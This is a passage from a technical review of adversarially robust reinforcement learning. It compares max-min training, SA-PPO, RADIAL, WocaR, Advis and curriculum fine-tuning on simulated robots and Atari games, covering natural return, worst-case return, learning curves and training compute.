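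Working is optimal in both states, so the consistency assumption holds and the two objectives share an optimum. The values below are averages over the two starting states.

| Policy | Natural value | Value under the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Work in both states | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Work only in the good state | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Rest in both states | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Work only in the poor state | −2.09 | −2.09 |

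Suppose the agent starts by resting in both states. Without an adversary, it can first learn to work in the good state, which raises its value to 0.22, and then in the poor state, which raises it to 1.03. With an adversary, the first change is harmful because the adversary swaps the two observations, making the agent work in the poor state and rest in the good one.

The agent can avoid this by raising its probability of working by the same amount in both states, because the adversary then has no difference to exploit. But its value still falls at first, from −0.65 to −0.94 when it works about 35% of the time, and doesn't recover until it works about 63% of the time. The value falls at least as low on every other route to the optimum. No small permitted change therefore improves on resting in both states, which makes it a stationary policy under the max-min objective, though not under the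 standard one.

Li and colleagues found that about a third of starting policies in this example end at a poor policy of this kind. The trapped policy is robust only because it ignores its observations. Its value is below the midpoint between the worst and best possible values.

The example proves that an adversary can create a trap even when both objectives have the same optimum, but it doesn't show how common such traps are. The adversary here can swap any two states, while an attacker with a small perturbation ball can only make a state look like its neighbours. Large networks can also change in many more directions than this policy, which has only two parameters.

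### Standard and max-min training on simulated robots

To see whether the same pattern occurs in larger tasks, Li and colleagues trained PPO agents with each objective on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained 17 agents per method on each robot and reported the median agent's results. The last two columns show its return under the most damaging of six attacks.

| Robot | Natural return, standard | Natural return, max-min | Change | Worst return, standard | Worst return, max-min |
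|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | −32% | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | −55% | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −72% | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −68% | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The paper gives the fall for Walker2d as 56%. Max-min training lowered the natural return and raised the worst return on all four robots. The worst attack removed at least 93% of each standard agent's natural return, compared with 52% for the max-min agent in Hopper and 4% in Ant. The max-min agents' percentages are smaller partly because their natural returns were lower to begin with, but their worst returns were also higher.

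The max-min agent for Hopper seems to have been far from the best natural behaviour. An attack based on estimated action values raised its return from 2,101 to 3,156 by making small changes to its inputs, so its low return wasn't due to the limits of the robot.

Max-min training failed more completely on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 348 inputs. Max-min training had a natural return of 551, compared with 5,227 for standard training. Its return under the most damaging of four attacks was also lower, at 522 compared with 910.

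### Slow, stuck or aiming for something else?

These low returns have at least three possible explanations. Max-min training may need more updates, it may be stuck at poor stationary policies, or the most robust policies may have low natural returns. The third explanation is possible because the consistency assumption probably doesn't hold exactly for these robots.

Another comparison counts against the last explanation on some robots. When Li and colleagues added the standard PPO loss to max-min training, the natural return rose by 76% in Hopper, 101% in Walker2d, 254% in HalfCheetah and 215% in Ant. The worst return also rose, by 13% in Hopper and 97% in Walker2d. In Humanoid, the natural return rose to 6,035 and the worst return to 5,637. Max-min training alone had therefore missed policies for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid that did better with and without an attack. In HalfCheetah the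 worst return hardly changed, and in Ant it fell by 28%, so robustness may require part of the reduction in Ant's natural return.

It is harder to tell whether training is slow or stuck. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation, and their remedy, BARPO, uses a weaker adversary to make the objective easier to optimise. But they trained for a fixed number of iterations, about 1,000 for the three smaller robots and 5,000 for Ant. The perturbation ball reached full size only after three-quarters of training, leaving the policy little time to adapt to the strongest attacks. They did not report final gradient sizes or continue the runs to see whether returns would rise.

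The benefit of adding the standard loss fits both explanations, because that loss could speed up a slow agent or free a stuck one. In the two-state example, adding the standard objective frees the agent that always rests, but only if the max-min objective's weight is below about 0.14.

Longer runs would help to separate the two explanations, although a very flat objective can look like a trap for a long time. Another test would be to start max-min training from a policy that already performs well after standard training. If the agent became more robust while keeping most of its natural return, that would show that training can reach good robust policies from that starting point, and that the difficulty is in reaching them from an untrained network.

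## What experiments show about learning speed, final return and compute

Most comparisons of robust training methods report the natural return at the end of training and the robust return under several attacks. Fewer include learning curves. Zhang et al. and Li et al. both plot them, but neither reports how many environment steps each method needs to reach a given return. The evidence on final returns and computing time is therefore much better than the evidence on how long an adversarial loss delays learning.

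### Training on attacked observations

The oldest approach, attacking the agent's observations while it gathers experience, has produced the clearest failures. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents this way on several Atari games. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agents adapted poorly, and in Pong their return under attack rose only from −21 to −5.

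In their own version, Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the frames. The agent's natural return fell from 34.0 to 25.4 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 1,126 in BankHeist, and the agent did not become more robust. Under attack, it scored 0 in Freeway, the same as a standard agent, and 9 in BankHeist, where the standard agent scored 56.

PPO did much worse. These are its natural returns after training with attacks on none, half or all of its steps:

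| Robot | No attacks | Half of steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

The attacked agents had learned almost nothing. The attack searched for the false observation with the lowest estimated state value. Zhang and colleagues point out that this value is the expected return from being in the false state, not from acting on the false observation in the true state. The attack could therefore disrupt training without showing the agent its most harmful mistakes.

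They also tested DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions that learns from stored experience. With attacks on every step, its natural return fell in four of five tasks, for example from 3,302 to 973 in Hopper. The natural returns published for attacks on half of the steps match the standard agent's in all five tasks, down to the standard deviations. This looks like a copying error, so these results are unusable as evidence.

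Agents can sometimes learn even when their observations are attacked. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PPO agents against adversaries that were also learning. After 2 million steps, the two versions of their method had natural returns of 3,261 and 3,106 in Hopper and 6,132 and 5,781 in Walker2d. They gradually enlarged the perturbation ball, which they consider important for convergence. If the earlier agents faced full-strength attacks from the start, that could explain much of their collapse, although the attacks and training settings also differed.

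### Learning curves

Training on unattacked experience with an added loss gave very different results. Zhang and colleagues plotted returns throughout training for at least 15 PPO and 15 SA-PPO runs on each of three robots. They found that SA-PPO's returns were consistently higher than PPO's in Humanoid and almost no lower in Hopper and Walker2d.

The radius of the perturbation ball grew steadily from zero over the first three-quarters of each run, so these curves don't show how a full-strength loss affects early training. In Hopper, the radius after 500,000 of the 2 million steps was a third of its final value of 0.075. If the policy's mean action shifts in proportion to the perturbation, the KL penalty grows with the square of the radius, so for a given policy the penalty at that point was a ninth of its final size.

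A programming error may have weakened the loss further. Andam and colleagues found that the original code incorrectly scaled the random noise in SA-PPO's gradient search, so the search could get stuck near its starting point while the ball was small. Most later methods inherited the error because they build on the same code. The version of SA-PPO that uses mathematical bounds doesn't need this search. It also did well in Humanoid, with a final natural return of 6,401 compared with 6,624 for the search version.

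SA-PPO's lead in Humanoid depends heavily on PPO's settings. With settings that other researchers had tuned for PPO, PPO reached a return of about 2,000 after 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues then found learning rates that raised it to about 5,000, while SA-PPO did about equally well with the old and new settings. SA-PPO's return went from roughly three times PPO's to 26% higher. The remaining lead seems real. When Li and colleagues later trained 17 agents per method on Humanoid, the median agent scored 6,315 with SA-PPO and 5,227 with PPO.

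Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) independently proposed much the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, mainly to make policies smooth rather than to resist attacks. They reported that agents learned more from the same amount of experience (better sample efficiency). One plausible reason is that the penalty steers training away from erratic policies, which rarely work well on a physical system.

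Adversarial training may also slow learning. Andam and colleagues excluded ACoE, a 2025 method that trains two additional networks, because it had not converged after 2 million steps. Li and colleagues plotted natural returns during max-min training and several variants, but not during standard PPO training, so the curves don't show whether those methods learn more slowly than PPO.

### Final natural returns

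Li and colleagues also compared three regularised methods with standard PPO on four robots. One of the regularised methods, WocaR (2022), trains an extra network to estimate returns under attack. The table gives the natural return of the median agent out of 17.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 3,518 | 3,254 | 3,629 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,875 | 2,531 | 4,226 |
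| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,780 | 4,739 | 4,723 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,367 | 4,358 | 4,069 |

SA-PPO's natural return was 14% higher than PPO's in Hopper and within about 5% of it on the other robots. RADIAL ranged from 6% above PPO in Hopper to 46% below it in Walker2d, and WocaR from 18% above in Hopper to 24% below in Ant. The effect of an adversarial loss on natural return therefore depends on both the loss and the task. None of the three methods reduced the return as much as max-min training, which lowered it by 32% to 72% on the same robots.

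SA-PPO was also much more robust than PPO. Under the worst of six attacks, its return was 2,355 in Ant and 1,286 in Hopper, compared with −3,107 and 79 for PPO.

The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, because the published standard deviations describe variation across 50 episodes played by one agent, not across the 17 training runs. In HalfCheetah, for instance, all three robust methods score 5% to 6% below PPO, and another set of runs could easily change that.

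RADIAL's low return in Walker2d is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained it for 4 million steps and the other methods for only 2 million, so too little experience probably doesn't explain the result. Andam and colleagues found the same weakness using their own code. RADIAL scored 3,114 in Walker2d, and SA-PPO scored 6,129. In both studies, RADIAL's natural return was just over half of SA-PPO's.

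The two groups agree even though they optimised different losses. Li and colleagues used RADIAL's official code, which doesn't match the formula in the RADIAL paper, while Andam and colleagues implemented the formula. RADIAL lowered natural return and added little robustness in Li and colleagues' tests, where its worst return in Walker2d was 426, compared with 336 for PPO.

When Zhang and colleagues added a similar penalty to DDPG, the natural return rose from 1,870 to between 3,318 and 4,540 in Walker2d, depending on whether they used a search or a bound, and from 1,487 to about 2,200 in Ant. It fell by 5% to 7% in Hopper and got slightly worse in Reacher, a simple arm-control task. However, they reported the agent whose return under attack was the median of 11 runs, and that agent's natural return may not be typical.

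Even with the same loss, the method used to find the worst observation can change the natural return. In Freeway, SA-DQN scored 33.9 with gradient search and 30.0 with bounds. In RoadRunner, it scored 34,032 with gradient search and 44,638 with bounds. Testing only one of these games could therefore lead to the wrong general conclusion about which method lowers natural return more.

### How tuning changes the apparent cost

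The weight $\kappa$ of the adversarial loss can matter as much as the choice of method. Li and colleagues varied $\kappa$ in BARPO, their modified version of max-min training. BARPO adds the weighted adversarial loss to the ordinary PPO loss, so it is the same as PPO when $\kappa = 0$.

| Weight | HalfCheetah, natural | HalfCheetah, worst attack | Ant, natural | Ant, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
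| 0 (PPO) | 5,048 | −213 | 5,381 | −3,107 |
| 0.1 | 5,133 | 749 | 5,596 | 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 | 3,181 | 5,557 | 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 | 3,436 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

At a weight of 0.1, the agents were more robust than PPO agents and had slightly higher natural returns. Larger weights made them more robust still, but in HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the natural return by 21% and raised the worst return by only 8%. In Hopper, by contrast, the natural return rose from 2,151 at 0.1 to about 3,650 at both 0.3 and 1.0.

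A paper can thus report almost any loss within this range, depending on the chosen weight. For Ant, Li and colleagues chose the weights of SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR to make those agents more robust. Smaller weights might have reduced RADIAL's 19% loss and WocaR's 24% loss on that task.

Andam and colleagues discarded agents with poor natural returns and then selected the most robust of the rest. They tried at least 90 combinations of settings for their own method and at most 72 for SA-PPO, and trained only three agents with each method's chosen settings. Their table of returns omits standard PPO, so it compares the robust methods with one another but doesn't show how much training for robustness reduces returns.

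In Hopper and Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues gave SA-PPO the learning rates that others had tuned for PPO and adjusted only the weight of the new loss. This probably favoured PPO, if it favoured either method, so SA-PPO's similar natural returns are stronger evidence that it can perform about as well as PPO when there is no attack.

### Where the computing time goes

On Atari, SA-DQN took roughly three times as long to train as DQN. On the simulated robots, Li and colleagues estimate that BARPO and other leading robust methods take about twice as long as PPO. A BARPO run took about two hours on each of the three smaller robots and nine on Ant, using a CPU alone.

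Andam and colleagues broke down the training time on HalfCheetah. Times in this table are relative to the total for standard PPO, which is set to 1. Their method, Advis, appears twice because they ran it with two setups.

| Method | Total | Collecting experience | Updating networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Advis, large batches | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Advis, similar batches | 1.42 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
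| SA-PPO | 1.86 | 0.32 | 1.53 |
| RADIAL | 2.03 | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| WocaR | 2.11 | 0.32 | 1.78 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.14 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| PA-ATLA | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |

In these measurements, PPO spent only about a fifth of its time collecting experience and most of the rest updating the networks. An adversarial loss slows the updates. For SA-PPO, computing the bounds alone took about half as long as an entire PPO run. Li and colleagues, however, write that simulating the robots takes up most of the training time.

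Small differences in the table are unreliable. SA-PPO collects experience exactly as PPO does, yet its collection time was 50% longer, so something other than the method must have affected the timing.

A better search could reduce the compute needed for the adversarial loss. Andam and colleagues tried power iteration as an alternative to SA-PPO's ten noisy gradient steps. Power iteration starts a tiny distance from the true observation in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and then jumps to the edge of the perturbation ball in the direction given by the gradient. One such step found a larger change in the policy than SA-PPO's ten steps did. Both changes were smaller than the upper limit given by the bounds.

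Oikarinen and colleagues reported that RADIAL needed 2 to 10 times less computation than earlier robust training. Its interval bounds take less computation than a long search or a tighter bound. In Andam and colleagues' timings, though, RADIAL took 10% longer than SA-PPO, and the two methods spent similar amounts of time on bounds. This suggests that RADIAL's saving came from its interval bounds rather than from its loss.

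### The price of a learned adversary

SA-PPO and RADIAL handle one observation at a time. An attacker could plan ahead, for example by making a robot lean slightly at every step until it falls. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA prepare the agent for such attacks by alternating between training the agent and training an adversary.

SA-ATLA's adversary outputs the false observation directly. Training it doubles the experience required, so SA-ATLA spent twice as long as SA-PPO collecting experience in the timings above. The adversary's task is also hard on complex robots such as Humanoid, where it would have to output 348 numbers at every step, one for each input.

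PA-ATLA's adversary chooses only a target action for the agent, which in Humanoid is 17 numbers. The method then uses a gradient step to look for a false observation that pushes the agent towards that action. Choosing only an action makes the adversary easier to train, but the method has to compute a gradient at every attacked step in the simulator. Collecting experience therefore took 2.4 times as long as an entire run of standard PPO.

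WocaR avoids attacking the agent during training. It uses bounds to work out which actions an attacker could cause in each state, and trains a second value network on the assumption that the worst of them will always happen. The target for that network is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat a)$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, and a perturbation could cause either of two actions in the next state, with worst-case values of 10 and 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. A standard agent that always takes the better action would expect 10 instead. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values.

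WocaR takes future attacks into account without any extra environment steps. It was still not much faster than SA-ATLA in Andam and colleagues' timings, because it trains another network and takes 50 gradient steps to find each minimum. Saving environment steps matters more on a real robot than in a fast simulator.

Off-policy algorithms reduce the experience they need by learning from each stored transition many times. The robust version of DDPG computes its penalty on the same stored observations as its task loss, and it was trained for the same 2 million environment steps as ordinary DDPG. Learning a long-term adversary from stored data is harder because the agent and the adversary both keep changing, so old data no longer reflect how they behave. Nakanishi and colleagues designed an off-policy method for this case that doesn't need separate interactions for the adversary.

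### Reusing ordinary experience

Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, estimates an agent's return under attack from runs without attacks. It uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate one policy's performance from data collected by another. It gives more weight to runs that the policy being evaluated is more likely to produce than the policy that collected them, and less weight to runs that it is less likely to produce.

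For each recorded action, Advis first bounds how far a perturbation could move the policy's output. It then computes a worst-case probability $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which is as low as the bounds allow for actions that were better than average and as high as they allow for the others. The weight of a run up to step $t$ is the product

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k\,|\,s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\,|\,s_k)}$$

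where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Suppose one run returned 10 and has a weight of 0.5, because an attack would make its good actions less likely. Another returned 2 and has a weight of 1.5. The ordinary average is 6, while the weighted average is $(0.5 \times 10 + 1.5 \times 2)/2 = 4$. One version of the Advis loss penalises the estimated drop of 2.

Products of many ratios quickly become extreme. If every ratio is 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and less than $10^{-45}$ after 1,000, so the run would have almost no effect on the estimate. Andam and colleagues therefore use short sections of each run, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and enlarge the perturbation ball gradually. Short sections keep the estimate stable but limit how far ahead it can capture the effects of an attack.

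The estimate is also approximate because Advis chooses the worst case separately for each action. The resulting probabilities in a state need not add up to 1, so they may not correspond to any attack an adversary could carry out.

In its fastest setup, Advis took 26% less time than PPO, but that setup ran five copies of the environment in parallel and used larger batches. With batches similar to the other methods', Advis took 42% longer than PPO and 24% less time than SA-PPO. Nearly half of the time it saved compared with SA-PPO came from computing the bounds faster. Both methods need bounds on the same network outputs, so at least this part of the saving probably comes from the remaining differences in setup.

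Under the strongest attacks, Advis had the highest return of the six methods in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In Walker2d, for example, it scored 2,155, while SA-PPO scored 401. But its natural returns were lower than SA-PPO's, by 2% in HalfCheetah, 27% in Hopper and 25% in Walker2d. A method that uses less compute to train against long-term attacks can therefore still lose substantial natural return.

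### Weak attacks can hide the cost

The attacks used in testing don't change an agent's natural return, but they often affect which agent the experimenter chooses. If the attacks are weak, an agent trained with a small adversarial weight may look robust enough, and the experimenter reports its high natural return. Passing a stronger test might have required a larger weight and a greater loss of natural return.

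Learned attackers are especially easy to underestimate because their strength depends on their own training settings. Andam and colleagues trained 432 configurations of one type of attacker against each of six robust agents. The strongest 5% of configurations overlapped little between agents, so an attacker tuned against one method may be weak against another. Their main comparison used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

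In HalfCheetah, WocaR's worst return was 2,270 in Li and colleagues' tests but −89 in Andam and colleagues' tests, where it also had the highest natural return of the six methods, 5,666. Besides using different attacks, the two studies trained WocaR differently. Li and colleagues used its official code, which leaves out part of the published method, while Andam and colleagues tested every method without the additional SA-PPO penalty that earlier work often included. Andam and colleagues' WocaR agent may have been closer to a standard agent.

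Thorough testing can require far more computation than training. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours per robot to evaluate the six methods against learned attackers, not counting the tests they used to choose settings. Li and colleagues selected the median agent of each method using four attacks that needed less computation, then ran the two most computationally intensive attacks only on those agents.

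## Making the policy robust after it has learned the task

If an adversarial loss does most of its harm while many greedy actions are still wrong, it should help to train the policy on the task first and add the loss later. Several well-known methods already do this to some extent, although their main descriptions rarely emphasize it. How much the delay helps is unclear, because few experiments vary only when the loss begins.

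### Reasons to wait

An agent that already plays well ranks the right action first in most of the states it visits. A loss that protects the top-ranked action therefore mostly protects good decisions, and it can lock in only the mistakes that remain.

Waiting until the agent has learned the task should help even more when training uses attacks on the agent as it runs. An untrained agent under attack rarely earns a reward, so it has little to learn from. A competent agent still earns some reward when an attack changes a few of its actions, so it can learn which responses work.

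Delaying the adversarial loss can also save computation. Zhang and colleagues needed 50 hours to train SA-DQN with bounds. The first 1.5 million steps had no adversarial loss and probably took about 4 hours, at the speed of standard DQN. The other 4.5 million took about 46 hours, so a step with the loss took about four times as long as a step without it. At these speeds, using the loss from the first step would take 62 hours, and using it only for the last million steps would take 23.

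The saving disappears if the robust phase follows a complete standard run. Training for 6 million standard steps and then 4.5 million robust ones would take 61 hours. However, one standard network can be the starting point for many robust ones. RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN both started from networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained and released.

### Reasons not to wait

A trained network may depend on features that an attacker can easily change. Suppose a robot can recognise a fork either by a painted sign, which changes a sensor reading by 1, or by a faint shadow, which changes another reading by 0.02. Standard training may produce a network that relies on the shadow if the shadow predicts the reward equally well. That network needs a weight of 50 on the shadow reading to change its output by 1, so an attack of size 0.05 can shift the output by 2.5. The same attack on the sign reading would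 shift the output of a network that used the sign by only 0.05. A robust network has to use the sign, but fine-tuning starts from a network that has learned to ignore it.

The best robust policy may also differ from the one the agent has already learned, if the standard and robust objectives don't share an optimum. A robot that runs fast with little margin for error might need a new gait to withstand attacks, rather than a steadier version of the old one. Small changes to the fast gait could all make it worse.

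Waiting also gives up any help the loss provides early in training. In Humanoid, SA-PPO had higher returns than PPO throughout training, which a late start could not have produced.

Starting late also often means little exploration, because DQN agents usually take fewer random actions as training goes on and the robust phase often keeps the final low rate. If 1% of actions are random and the game has ten actions, the agent tries each suboptimal action in about 0.1% of its visits to a state. In the lock-in model, a hinge with a weight of 0.01 then has a strength of $0.01/0.001 = 10$, far more than is needed to make a mistake permanent. Even if the model exaggerates the danger, it suggests that a late start leaves fewer mistakes to lock in but makes each one harder to correct.

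### When the loss actually begins

The published schedules differ widely. In this table, "M" means million steps, and the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ starts at or very near zero unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Standard training first | Adversarial loss begins at | How the attack grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1.5M | 1.5M | $\varepsilon$ grows over 4M, then 0.5M at full size |
| RADIAL-DQN | 6M | 6M | $\varepsilon$ grows over 4M, then 0.5M at full size |
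| CAR-DQN | 6M | 6M | $\varepsilon$ grows over 4M, then 0.5M at full size |
| WocaR-DQN | 2M without the worst-case term | 2M for the worst-case term | $\varepsilon$ grows gradually; the worst-case weight rises from 0 to 0.5 over 4M |
| SA-DDPG | 1M | 1M | $\varepsilon$ grows over 0.5M, then 0.5M at full size |
| SA-PPO, Hopper and Walker2d | none | 0 | $\varepsilon$ grows over 1.5M, then 0.5M at full size |
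| RADIAL-PPO, simulated robots | 1.024M | 1.024M | $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially, then linearly, within 3.072M |
| RADIAL-A3C, Atari | 20M | 20M | $\varepsilon$ grows over 6.7M, then 3.3M at full size |

(A3C is a policy-gradient method in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel.)

Of these methods, only SA-PPO applies its loss from the first update, but its perturbation ball starts at zero size. SA-DQN uses joint training for three quarters of its run. RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN use robust fine-tuning, since they start from a network that has finished standard training. We can therefore learn little from the main DQN results about how a full-strength adversarial loss would affect an untrained agent.

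WocaR-DQN, introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), is harder to classify. It combines a penalty on changed decisions with a term that favours actions with high worst-case values. The penalty follows the growing $\varepsilon$, while the worst-case term starts after 2 million steps and grows more slowly. The printed pseudocode instead applies the growing weight to the ordinary value, so early training would use only worst-case values. This contradicts the paper's description and is probably a misprint.

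Increasing $\varepsilon$ gradually makes the start of robust training gentler under some losses than others. RADIAL's loss and SA-PPO's KL penalty are both zero when $\varepsilon$ is zero, but SA-DQN's hinge loss has a fixed margin and can already be active. If two actions have estimated values of 1.00 and 0.99 and the margin is 0.1, the hinge pushes the values apart at full strength as soon as it is introduced. RADIAL's loss has no effect on them until the bounds on each value reach plus or minus 0.0025, and then it pushes them apart only weakly. A slow increase in $\varepsilon$ therefore protects decisions between actions with similar values much better under RADIAL than under SA-DQN.

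### What fine-tuning does to a trained agent

Oikarinen and colleagues give the clearest before-and-after results. The "before" columns show the standard DQN agents, and the "after" columns show the same networks after 4.5 million steps of RADIAL training. The attacks change each pixel by at most 1/255.

| Game | Natural return, before | Natural return, after | Return under attack, before | Return under attack, after |
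|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 33.4 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 1,350 | 30 | 1,350 |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 | 44,495 | 0 | 44,445 |

Robust fine-tuning can protect very fragile networks against at least small attacks, with almost no loss of natural return. With A3C, the natural return fell by about 7% in BankHeist and rose by about 1% in RoadRunner.

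These comparisons don't include an agent that continues standard training for another 4.5 million steps, which would be a useful control. Zhang and colleagues point out that most DQN papers train for 20 million frames rather than 6 million, so the standard agents might have kept improving. An agent whose return stays the same during fine-tuning could still end up with a lower return than if it had continued standard training.

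Fine-tuning can also destroy most of what a competent agent has learned. RADIAL's margin is normally half of the estimated difference between two actions. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised that share to three quarters, the natural return was only 4,870 for the RoadRunner agent and 896 for the BankHeist agent. Attacks of up to 5/255 did not change either return. Oikarinen and colleagues think the strict margin made the agents collapse to a simple policy. Lowering the share to one quarter also hurt the RoadRunner agent, whose natural return fell to 20,385.

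The CAR-DQN experiments include milder declines, for SA-DQN in BankHeist and RADIAL in RoadRunner. Both agents started from a network with 6 million steps of standard training, so the early mistakes of an untrained agent can't explain the declines.

Both sets of experiments include SA-DQN, but its hinge loss starts at different times. The original agents first trained normally for 1.5 million steps, and the later ones for 6 million. Both then trained for 4.5 million steps with the hinge loss, using gradient search. The table gives the natural return, followed by the return under attacks of size 1/255.

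| Game | Loss begins after 1.5M steps | Loss begins after 6M steps |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 33.6 / 23.4 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,249 / 966 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 33,380 / 20,482 |

If these are separate training runs, another 4.5 million steps of standard training made almost no difference. In RoadRunner, both versions were well below the standard agent's natural return of over 40,000, so the extra training didn't prevent that loss. But the numbers are so close that some of the later ones may come from the agents that Zhang and colleagues released, in which case they wouldn't be evidence about timing.

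SA-DDPG had higher natural returns than DDPG in Ant and Walker2d. Its penalty was added only halfway through training, so any real gains must have come from the second half.

### Late training can still distort action values

Delaying robust training may protect how well the agent learns the greedy policy without protecting its values for the other actions. Korkmaz found that agents trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN ranked actions in the wrong order. If those agents followed the published schedules, they all had a standard training phase first, which for two of the methods was a complete training run. Robust training would then have caused the misordering in agents that were already competent.

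A late start could make this disorder worse, because by then the agent rarely tries suboptimal actions, so the task loss seldom corrects the hinge loss's effect on their values. A standard network may start with accurate values for those actions and gradually lose them without any visible change in its play.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the accuracy of the highest values directly by comparing each network's predictions during an episode of Freeway with the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect. SA-DQN consistently overestimated the reward, and its error was larger than RADIAL's. This supports Korkmaz's inference that SA-DQN inflates values, though it is only one episode of one game. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the overestimation to SA-DQN's fixed margin, which they say is 1. The values of many actions in Freeway probably differ by much less than that.

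They also suspected that stricter margins in the loss make it harder for the policy to recover from wrong action values, even during fine-tuning. In RoadRunner, a more symmetrical version of RADIAL, which also applies pressure when the agent takes a low-valued action, had a natural return of 34,905, compared with 44,495 without this change. They did not test this explanation separately, and in BankHeist the two versions had similar natural returns.

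Copying the trained policy into a second network would leave the original values unchanged. The second network would learn to predict the first one's actions, with a penalty for changing its prediction under attack. The task then resembles image classification, with the chosen actions as labels. But the second network would also learn the first network's mistakes, and it may do badly in states that the first network never visited. Fischer and colleagues used a related method that trains the two networks together. Zhang and colleagues report that its natural return was close to a standard agent's in Freeway but only about 239 in BankHeist.

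### Increasing the attack in stages

A longer robust phase can train the policy against increasingly strong attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses this approach with perturbations up to 25/255, compared with the usual 1/255. The idea came from image classification, where other researchers had already trained networks on gradually stronger attacks.

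One method starts from a RADIAL-DQN agent that is robust to attacks of size up to 3/255 and raises the target size by 1/255 at a time. At each stage, it trains several copies of the current agent for 4.5 million frames and scores each copy by adding its natural return to the average of its returns under attacks of the new and previous sizes. The best copy becomes the starting point for the next stage. A faster version skips any stages at which the agent is already robust enough.

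Wu and Vorobeychik compared this with two simpler methods that start from a standard DQN agent. One trains against a single target in one run. The other, a naive curriculum, goes through the same small increases but trains only one copy at each stage. The table shows returns under the most damaging of four attacks, for the median of three repetitions of each method.

| Game and attack size | Single target | Naive curriculum | Best of several copies | Best copy, with skipping |
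|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 20/255 | −20.8 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 15/255 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| BankHeist, 10/255 | 6 | 1 | 989 | 664 |

Wu and Vorobeychik reported the simpler methods at their best, choosing the best training target for the single-target method and the best stage for the naive curriculum. Both methods still failed almost completely in Pong and BankHeist. Standard training followed by robust training is therefore not enough for large perturbations, even when they grow slowly.

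The staged agents kept nearly all of their skill at the task. The agents in the "best of several copies" column had natural returns of 21.0 in Pong, 34.0 in Freeway and 1,286 in BankHeist, compared with 21.0, 33.9 and 1,326 for standard DQN. Robustness to large attacks doesn't have to reduce natural return much in these games.

The improvement took a lot of training. In Pong, the version without skipping used 66 training runs, or about 300 million frames. Skipping reduced this to about 19 runs, or 87 million frames. That is fewer than the 25 runs the naive curriculum would need to reach 25/255 in steps of 1/255, so more training can't explain why the version with skipping did better than the naive curriculum in Pong. Starting from a robust agent, choosing among copies, or both must have mattered.

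Wu and Vorobeychik's observations support protecting task performance throughout the process. They found that agents with high natural returns were considerably more stable in later stages, so they included natural return in the score they used to choose a copy. When they continued training with RADIAL's loss instead of attacks, a large drop in natural return often came with a drop in robustness, as the agent began to collapse. They stopped this training after two successive stages in which no copy kept an acceptable natural return.

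Fine-tuning could still damage a good agent. In RoadRunner, one combination of the two training methods needed a learning rate of 0.000000125, a thousandth of the usual rate, to prevent a significant fall in natural return. For Pong, Wu and Vorobeychik could not combine the methods because RADIAL training had left the network with almost no gradient that the attack could use. The agent was still vulnerable to stronger attacks.

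PPO was easier to train. On FruitBot, a game with varying levels, training against a single target already improved natural return and robustness to perturbations up to 20/255. Wu and Vorobeychik found PPO stable enough to train only one copy per stage, so the elaborate selection process may mainly compensate for DQN's instability.

### Trained and untrained agents under attack

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) tested the starting point more directly in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained simulated vehicles to drive to a goal, and a separate adversary to steer them to a different one. The adversary added disturbances to the vehicles' actions, as if someone had tampered with the motors, but did not falsify their observations.

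Lee and colleagues tried three ways of making the driving agent robust. In the first two, the agent started untrained and faced either an adversary that was learning at the same time or one that had finished learning. Neither worked. In the third, they continued training an already trained agent under attack, and its return rose.

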